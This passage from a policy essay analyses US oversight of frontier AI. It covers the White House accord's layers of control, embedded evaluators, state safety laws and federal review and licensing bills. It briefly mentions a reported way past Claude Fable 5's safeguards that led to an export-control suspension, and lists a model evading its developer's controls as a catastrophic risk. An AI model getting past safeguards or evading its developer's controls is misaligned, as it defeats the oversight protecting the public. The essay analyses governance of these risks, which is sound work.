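Under the second option, the government sets a minimum and leaves everything above it to the labs. For models over the NSA's threshold, the minimum might include SL3 security for the weights, a test of the filters by people outside the lab, and a test of whether the model stays within its assigned task. A lab could rewrite its framework as often as it wanted but would still have to meet the minimum. This would also address Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pledge, since competitors would have to meet the same conditions. However, a voluntary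 minimum binds only the labs that accept it, and an American one doesn't bind foreign labs.

Labs may also treat a minimum as all they need to do, and officials who want American companies to stay ahead may set it too low. It would need regular updates, because a requirement based on last year's tests could be worthless by the time a lab has to meet it. Models beat AISI's Zero Energy range, for example, sooner than AISI expected.

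The government could instead decide for itself whether a model is safe to release. It would then matter much less if a lab rewrote its framework. But officials would need to know nearly everything the lab knows, and they couldn't learn that in a month with a nearly finished model. The GPT-6.1 Astra case is a warning, because the lab's own researchers found the problem and had reason to look for it. If the government took over the decision, a lab might also start to see its job as passing the government's test. The order's ban on licensing is also an obstacle to making the government's decision binding.

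I think a minimum is the best of the three, plus a check on the lab's own promises. The lab would still be responsible for finding dangers that no official has thought of, and it couldn't use a rival's carelessness to justify dropping the basic protections.

### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed on 29 September is closer to the first option. AP counted 308 words in it. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of control, which work like this:

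- Each company monitors the abilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats, and ensures that they don't break into systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
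- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord covers more dangers than the June order, and it applies during training. But the company decides what "as intended" means, so an auditor could truthfully report that weak controls were working as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor and no single method of testing. The signatories are to meet regularly and write standards together. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development. A minimum set by the government would carry less of that risk, since the companies wouldn't need to agree on it among themselves.

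The meeting on 3 December produced dates. Reuters lists them from a White House statement:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have the independent board committee meet and review compliance |

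The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have little to audit against. That month could be useful if the auditors help write the standards, although they would then be partly judging their own work. The last commitment is weaker than the others because the companies will only "aim" to hold the meeting.

David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI's safety team, told AP that the accord is "no substitute for hard law" and pointed out that new models now arrive within weeks of each other. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute compared it unfavourably with the voluntary commitments that leading labs made under President Biden, which included specific guidelines for tests and reports. The White House didn't directly answer AP's questions about how it would monitor the companies. The signatories do accept that "over time" it may make sense to turn the steps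 into law.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, is now partly responsible for federal policy in this area. It is led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. They have 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. The report is therefore due about 1 February 2027, the day after the companies' standards are due, so they could judge whether the companies met their deadlines. None of the four runs NIST or the NSA, the agencies with the most relevant testing experience.

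### Evaluators inside the lab

An embedded evaluator works inside a lab for an extended period, with access similar to an employee's. They can read internal messages, watch training runs and talk to staff, so they can check things that model testing can't show, such as whether people follow the lab's own rules when a deadline is close.

METR did something close to this at Anthropic in the autumn, when it analysed about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI's own contribution was a large part of the reason. METR was assessing something close to what Anthropic's threshold for AI research covers, and few outsiders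 could have assessed it from published test scores.

METR cautioned that the speed-up might apply only to tasks that a computer can grade, or that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress. METR's staff disagreed on some points, and Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates. METR takes no payment for this work, which protects its independence, but it depends on the companies for access, and it took part because Anthropic had invited it.

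Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, told AP that evaluators who answer to a company are open to undue pressure. Staff who raise concerns may be in an even weaker position. In October three OpenAI researchers said that the company had fired them and that fear and unclear rules were holding back safety work. OpenAI replied that the researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. An outsider can't tell from these statements who is right, but an embedded evaluator with a right to report to someone outside the lab might be able to.

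In his November essay, Amodei proposes a law that would include embedded evaluators and mandatory risk assessments before training and internal deployment. In October OpenAI told AP that it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them. The terms of those contracts will matter more than whether the assessors are called "embedded". At a minimum, an evaluator should be able to choose what to examine, stay until the agreed date even if the findings are unwelcome, and say publicly that the lab has removed something. Anthropic's rules already let outside reviewers of its risk reports do the last of these.

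Evaluators of this kind would suit a federal review well because they could warn officials months ahead that a model was approaching the hacking threshold, and later tell them whether the lab had released the version they tested. The thirty-day limit would also be less restrictive if evaluators had already been monitoring the model for six months.

### State laws

Some states already require safety frameworks by law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow one. In it, a developer must explain how it protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering and how it manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. It also can't make materially false or misleading claims about following the framework. The state's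 attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties starting 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. Illinois goes further and requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring. In October, California adopted laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors, which could help with a weakness of the federal accord, since the accord lets each company pick its own auditor.

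These laws give developers more reason to follow their frameworks but don't make it much harder to weaken them. A California developer can drop a promise if it publishes the change and gives a reason. Anthropic explained its February rewrite at length, and a similar explanation would presumably satisfy the rule. The disclosure on weights is also general, so a lab can describe its approach without revealing how many people can copy a model. Labs have good security reasons not to publish that number.

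The labs have also kept their legal promises separate from their voluntary ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its compliance document for California's law and the European Union's code of practice. When OpenAI (2026) published it in May, the company said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included internal practices beyond what the law required. Anthropic likewise covers California's requirements in a separate compliance framework. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, calls that framework weaker than the company's main policy and says it contains no binding provisions on internal deployment (thezvi, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

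Separate documents make some sense for a lab, because a company that could be fined for every missed goal would set easier goals. But the legally binding promises may not be the ones that governed the decision on a model like Astra. A federal reviewer would have to ask for both documents, and for the internal record of which one the lab's leaders used.

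## Voluntary review, compulsory review and licensing

A federal reviewer who wants a lab's internal records needs either the lab's consent or a legal power to demand them. The June order relies on consent. But a review can be called "voluntary" whether the lab consents because it finds the review useful or because it fears what officials may do if it refuses.

There are roughly four degrees of compulsion:

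- Invitation. The government offers a review, and a lab that declines loses only the benefits of the review.
- Pressure. No law obliges the lab to take part, but officials control something it needs, such as contracts or export permission, and it has reason to think a refusal would be costly.
- Compulsory examination. The lab must by law hand over the model and answer questions. Afterwards it may release the model even if the examiners objected.
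- Licensing. The lab may not release the model until a public authority approves it.

Compulsory review and licensing differ most clearly when officials do nothing. If the law only requires a review by a certain date, the lab can release its model once the date passes, but under licensing it cannot release the model without a licence. Some bills mix the two by requiring a review and giving the government an emergency power to stop a release. The government then has to justify stopping a model, whereas under licensing the lab has to justify releasing it.

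A licence can also cover a whole company, as a bank's charter does. A 2023 framework from Senator Blumenthal's office would have made developers of advanced models register with an independent oversight body and maintain risk management and testing programmes. Representative Pramila Jayapal released a stricter plan on 1 October. Under it, Congress itself would decide whether each AI company valued at $1 billion or more may do business, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). High-risk systems would separately need federal approval before release.

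### The interruption of Claude Fable 5

The June review is formally voluntary. Anthropic's shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every customer that same month is the best evidence of what else the government can do.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export-control directive at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the directive, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The directive didn't cover American customers, but Anthropic disabled the models for everyone to make sure it complied, presumably because it couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality.

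Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, so the interruption lasted about 18 days.

The reason for the directive is less certain. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get past Fable's safeguards. According to 9to5Mac, an administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have gotten past Mythos's safeguards. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, identifies the company as Amazon and adds that the White House worried about China's access to the model. Which model was involved may not matter much, because the two share the same weights, and someone who got past all of Fable's filters would have something close to Mythos.

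Anthropic thought the evidence was weak. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor flaws that were already known, and it said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. The government's letter gave no details, and officials had described their evidence only verbally. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, and outsiders have little from the government to check it against. But it is hard to dismiss the company's broader point that every model on the market has some narrow jailbreak, so a rule that recalled models for having one would stop nearly all releases.

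The Fable case suggests that a review before release may not settle whether the government will later restrict a model. US officials had helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. According to Axios, the administration had also tried and failed to stop Anthropic from releasing the model. When new information arrived, Commerce required a licence for the "export, re-export or domestic transfer" of what the directive covered. The June order's bar on licensing did not prevent this requirement, since it covers only the review in section 3.

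None of this proves that Commerce was punishing Anthropic for going ahead, since the jailbreak report is another possible explanation. But other labs could reasonably conclude that ignoring a request from the administration was risky.

### How voluntary the present arrangement is

Besides export controls, the government can put pressure on labs through military procurement. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems, after the company refused to drop contract limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. The dispute was about how the military could use a model, not about testing models before release, so it isn't evidence that officials forced any lab into a review. But a lab in a dispute with one department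 could also lose business from other companies, because firms that work for the Pentagon may have to stop using a designated supplier in that work.

Ordinary contracts give officials milder leverage. An agency can make a security review a condition of buying a model, as a large company might. This needs no new law, and the lab gets a sale in return. But it affects only labs that want the agency's business, and a lab could sell the agency a reviewed model while releasing a riskier one to everyone else.

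Officials can effectively pressure a lab without openly threatening it. Suppose a review would delay a launch by five days, while refusing it might lead to an interruption as long as Fable's. If the lab counts only lost days, it should accept the review when refusing would raise the chance of such an interruption by more than about 28 percentage points. The actual threshold is probably much lower, because a sudden shutdown also hurts customers who already depend on the model.

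The present arrangement is therefore better described as pressure than as invitation. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) go further in *The strongest AI bills yet*, suggesting that a bill to license models would "in effect" formalise the administration's current approach. The delay of GPT-5.6 and the reports that officials clear trusted partners give this some support. But no general rule keeps an unreviewed model off the market, and the White House maintains that the companies decide when to release. A lab that refused a request now may or may not face consequences, whereas under licensing it would at least know that releasing the model without a licence was illegal.

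### Legal grounds for compulsion

President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, required reports from companies training models above a set computing threshold. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, including the power to collect information from companies. The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of tests in which people attacked the model. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report their clusters. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in 2024 to make the reports quarterly, but never finalised it.

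These duties were not compulsory examination, because officials would have received the labs' own results without testing anything themselves. A president could revive them without new legislation as long as the Act remained in force, though Congress must periodically renew most of it. But a power to collect information seems a weak basis for stopping a release.

Export controls are much stronger, as Anthropic found. American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so a directive about exports could reach a lab's own staff in California. Congress also exempted most export-control decisions from the usual rules on public comment and court review, so officials can act quickly. Greenberg Traurig calls the June directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind. A rule from January 2025 would have required licences to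 export the weights of the largest closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it that May.

Export controls, though, are a poor way to review models. They concern who gets a technology and where, so a directive that worked as written would still leave American criminals with access. They also generally don't apply to software that anyone may download, so they are hard to use against open models. And a lab can't prepare for a directive that officials may issue at any time, based on evidence the lab hasn't seen.

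Congress could create a clearer power, but the law would have to survive a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", a government restriction that blocks speech before publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, despite the government's claim that this would harm national security. Computer code can also count as speech. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, a federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that export licensing of encryption code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules, so the decision never became binding precedent.

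It is unclear how far this reasoning extends to AI models. Programmers can read source code and use it to exchange ideas, but nobody can read the billions of numbers in a model's weights. A closed model isn't published; customers use it as a service on the lab's servers. A rule about when a company may offer that service looks more like product safety regulation than censorship. The objection is stronger for a lab that wants to publish its weights, because a licensing law would directly forbid it from sharing a file without a license.

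A law can allow some advance review even when speech is involved. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film licensing, the Supreme Court required that the censor decide quickly and carry the burden of proof, and that a court review the decision promptly. A law on AI models would be safer from legal challenge if it included the same protections. Several of the AI bills now in Congress include some of them.

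### The bills compared

Tam noted in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that none of the proposals for mandatory requirements had become law by late November. The proposals differ most in who examines the model and whether anyone can block its release.

MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which would put the NSA in charge of the review and extend it to biological, chemical and radiological weapons. The original FRONTIER Act relies on private "independent verification organisations" that the Commerce Department would license, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to his news release, carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still an outline, which its sponsors published on 19 November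 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Anthropic's draft bill became public through a leak to Politico, whose report Bot Mutiny summarises in *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

In the table, a dash marks a point that the cited accounts don't address.

| Proposal | Reviewer | Points of review | Power to block | If the reviewer is late | State law |
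|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Before first release and after substantial changes | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations | The lab may release | – |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers, under a Commerce regulator | Before release | No release without approval | The model presumably waits | Stronger state laws survive |
| FRONTIER Act, original | Licensed independent verifiers, for the largest labs | Continuous | Commerce can issue emergency orders | Release doesn't wait for a review | Bars new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports |
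| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verifiers | – | Government can block dangerous models | – | Stronger state laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the labs | Before internal and outside deployment | Commerce can block unacceptably dangerous models | – | Stronger state laws survive |
| AI Safety Board bill | A new board | Before release | – | – | – |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None before release | After an incident | Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown | Not applicable | – |
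| Anthropic's draft | Registered independent evaluators | Periodic | Only for an imminent risk of very serious harm | – | Overrides some state laws |

The American AI Security Act is closer to licensing than Gottheimer's talk of "reviews" suggests. If the NSA finishes on time and recommends changes, the lab generally has to make them before releasing the model. But if the NSA misses its deadline, the lab may release the model anyway. An understaffed agency would therefore approve models by default, and a lab might benefit from answering questions slowly. The review period should probably pause while the NSA waits for information from the lab.

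#### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would have verifiers monitor the largest labs continuously, rather than require a model to pass a review before release. The verifiers would have access to records that the public sees only in redacted form. They would judge whether a lab has reduced risk enough for a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier that finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to inform the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

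The Secretary could then restrict the model's development, release or use inside the lab. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. It would require only a preliminary determination, and the Secretary could skip the usual warning if the danger were too imminent to allow one. A final order would require a written finding, last up to 90 days, and continue only with a new finding. The lab could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. A lab that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and its wilful violations would be crimes.

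These rules include most of what the Supreme Court asked for in the film case, although the lab has to start the challenge. They would also have made the action against Fable 5 harder to justify. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or destroy property worth $1 billion in one incident. Help with weapons counts only if it isn't otherwise publicly available. Anthropic's claim that other models could find the same flaws would have been central to the hearing, and officials would have had to answer it in writing.

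The bill might still have left room for the June directive. It makes emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model "on imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds". A Commerce lawyer could argue that keeping a model away from China is a different ground, and that export controls remain available. To prevent a similar directive, Congress would have to address export controls directly.

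#### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft sets a similar limit. The government could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. The second claim is plausible, because today's export controls give officials a broad power with few conditions. Officials had used that power against Anthropic four months earlier.

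The limit could be too high for the problems labs have reported. The breach of Hugging Face was serious but, judging by public accounts, caused far less than $1 billion in damage. If OpenAI had wanted to release the model involved a week later, officials would have had to show that something far worse was imminent to block it. The evaluators in Anthropic's draft, whom the labs could pay, would have to report such a risk to Commerce within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The draft forbids payment that depends on the results, but evaluators would still want the labs to hire them again.

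Anthropic told Politico that the draft only put into law the proposals it had supported since June. Its public position has since become stricter. On 30 November Dario Amodei proposed independent tests with government authority to block models officials consider unsafe, plus safety thresholds that a company must meet before developing its models further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. He also suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a powerful new model to build its successor.

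#### The SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the new bills, even though only the MONITOR Act has full licensing. Under the SAFE AI Act, government staff would do the testing, and the rules would cover a lab's internal use of its models, which most of the other bills leave out. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models may improve and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The bill would also make developers liable when a model harms outsiders through actions nobody intended.

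The bill's drawback is that most of it would take effect only after 18 months, although Commerce would get its emergency powers almost at once. Epoch AI found in 2026 that the top model typically held its place for about seven weeks. At that pace, roughly eleven models could take the lead during those 18 months.

Some of the delay is unavoidable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned in June that federal plans depended on test methods, ways of measuring loss of control and certified assessors that did not exist yet. Building them would take several years. A law that required every model to pass a certified test next spring would either stop all releases or produce certificates that mean very little. The MONITOR Act would be especially exposed, because a lab couldn't release anything until an approved verifier was ready.

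The institute's greater worry was that Congress could override state laws at once while the federal rules took years to arrive, leaving a period with neither. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the June discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would have suspended for three years state rules on how companies build models. The original FRONTIER Act narrowed this to three subjects. Trahan's revision goes further and lets states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one.

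That concession removes much of what the industry hoped to get from a federal law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the number depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast companies would adopt AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws, so the industry's position was weak even before the elections.

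### The case for compulsion

A lab can decline a voluntary review, and a lab with something to hide has the most reason to do so. Gottheimer therefore argues that voluntary testing can't replace national security oversight. The leading labs already cooperate, which is the usual reply to this argument, but some of that cooperation now takes place under pressure. Neither pressure nor goodwill is a dependable basis for a security policy. A new company with a very capable model and no ties to Washington might see no reason to take part.

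Competition makes the problem worse, even if every lab would prefer careful reviews. Suppose two labs share a market equally, and if one spends a month on a review while the other skips it, the faster lab gains a tenth of the market. Each lab is then better off skipping the review whatever the other does. If both skip it, each still has half the market, but neither model has been reviewed. A law that makes both labs wait leaves their shares unchanged and gets both models reviewed. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its promise to pause.

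Concern for their reputation pushes labs in the other direction, since customers may leave a company whose model causes a disaster. This incentive works best when people can trace the harm to a particular lab, and a criminal who uses a model to hack into a hospital's network usually won't reveal which model it was.

The third reason comes from the Fable case, and it applies even to people who distrust regulators. Officials can already stop a model, but they give the lab no published standard, written evidence or deadline. A statute could require them to provide all three. In its June statement, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A lab that wants to avoid arbitrary treatment may be safer under a compulsory review than under a voluntary one whose actual terms are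 unwritten.

### The case against

Many critics worry about delay, and their argument is strongest against licensing. Officials will be held responsible if a model they approve later does harm, but hardly anyone will blame them if a useful model arrives three months late, so they will tend to ask for one more test. Automatic release at the deadline corrects this, but it lets through models that nobody has finished examining. Allowing extensions only with written reasons, along with an emergency power for the worst cases, seems like a fair compromise.

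Large companies may also benefit from rules that smaller ones can't afford. If a review costs $10 million in staff time and fees, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 20% for one with $50 million. People raised this concern in 2023, when Sam Altman told a Senate committee that he favoured licensing the most capable models. Most of the current bills exempt small developers or give them lighter duties, which protects competition but leaves a gap if a small company trains a dangerous model cheaply. The government could close that gap by paying for the tests when a small company's model passes the capability threshold.

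Big labs can also gain influence over the people who check them. The original FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether the verifiers remain independent of the industry. Government testers who don't depend on the labs for fees are less exposed to this influence, though they may hope to work for a lab later.

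The risk of political misuse is the most serious objection to licensing. An administration that can refuse a licence can delay a critic's product or approve a friend's, and it may be able to keep its reasons secret by citing national security. Several of the bills would give the decision to the Commerce Secretary, who sent the June letter to Anthropic. Under the original FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would also appoint the official who licenses the verifiers. Jayapal's plan would go further and have Congress decide which large companies may exist, which would invite heavy lobbying.

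Supporters can answer that the administration already has this kind of influence, and that a good statute would reduce it. That argument holds for emergency orders that require written findings and a hearing. It is weaker for licensing, because a hostile official could hold up a release by doing nothing, and the lab would have to persuade a court to order approval. This favours compulsory examination with a narrow power to block releases over full licensing, at least until there is a reliable test for models to pass.

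President Trump objects that regulation would ruin American companies. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that on 14 September he asked when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". His supporters add that China would gain from any American delay.

How much China gains from a delay depends on what is delayed. A 30-day review before release makes customers wait, but the lab can keep using the model for its own research, so its technical lead needn't shrink. Limits on internal use could shrink it. Suppose a lab produces a new generation every six months and is four months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival. If the limits delayed each generation by a full 60 to 90 days, the lead would be gone within two generations. The real loss would be smaller, because researchers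 can do other work while they wait. Still, the argument about China is much stronger against the SAFE AI Act's limits on internal development than against a short review before release.

Amodei accepts part of this argument. He opposes a full pause because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first, but he thinks American labs should still slow down. Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down isn't enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders want to permanently ban "superintelligent" systems, so no review or licence would make them legal.

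### What the November elections changed

From January 2027, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and Frame's roundup for November. Democrats will therefore decide which bills get hearings and votes. Before the elections, House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, and the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a hearing in the Energy and Commerce Committee.

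The new Democratic majorities are too small to pass a law alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and, with every member voting, about 31 House Republicans to override him. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) therefore calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain, although it identifies openings where both parties agree.

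Some Republicans already support compulsory rules. Maloy co-sponsors the SAFE AI Act, Lawler the American AI Security Act and Nathaniel Moran the AI Kill Switch Act. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, which may give other Republicans a reason to support such rules. But the poll doesn't show which safety bill voters want, and many may have been thinking of electricity costs.

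The elections also helped supporters of state laws. Ted Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, told Bloomberg Government that he would reject a bill that bars states from exceeding federal standards, Broadband Breakfast reports. Democrats took full control of six more state governments, which gives the industry more reason to want a single federal rule, but Congress is now less willing to pass one.

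Democrats could also disagree among themselves over which House committee should handle the subject. Several have a claim to it. Gottheimer's bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee, and the AI Kill Switch Act went to Homeland Security. Incoming committee leaders were reportedly lobbying against a special panel on AI that might take the subject from them.

Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the current session ends. Otherwise it will expire on 3 January, like every other bill that hasn't become law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The new majority's committee chairs can immediately demand documents and call officials to testify, without Republican votes or the President's signature. The seven-page framework that the administration has refused to release would be an obvious first document to demand.
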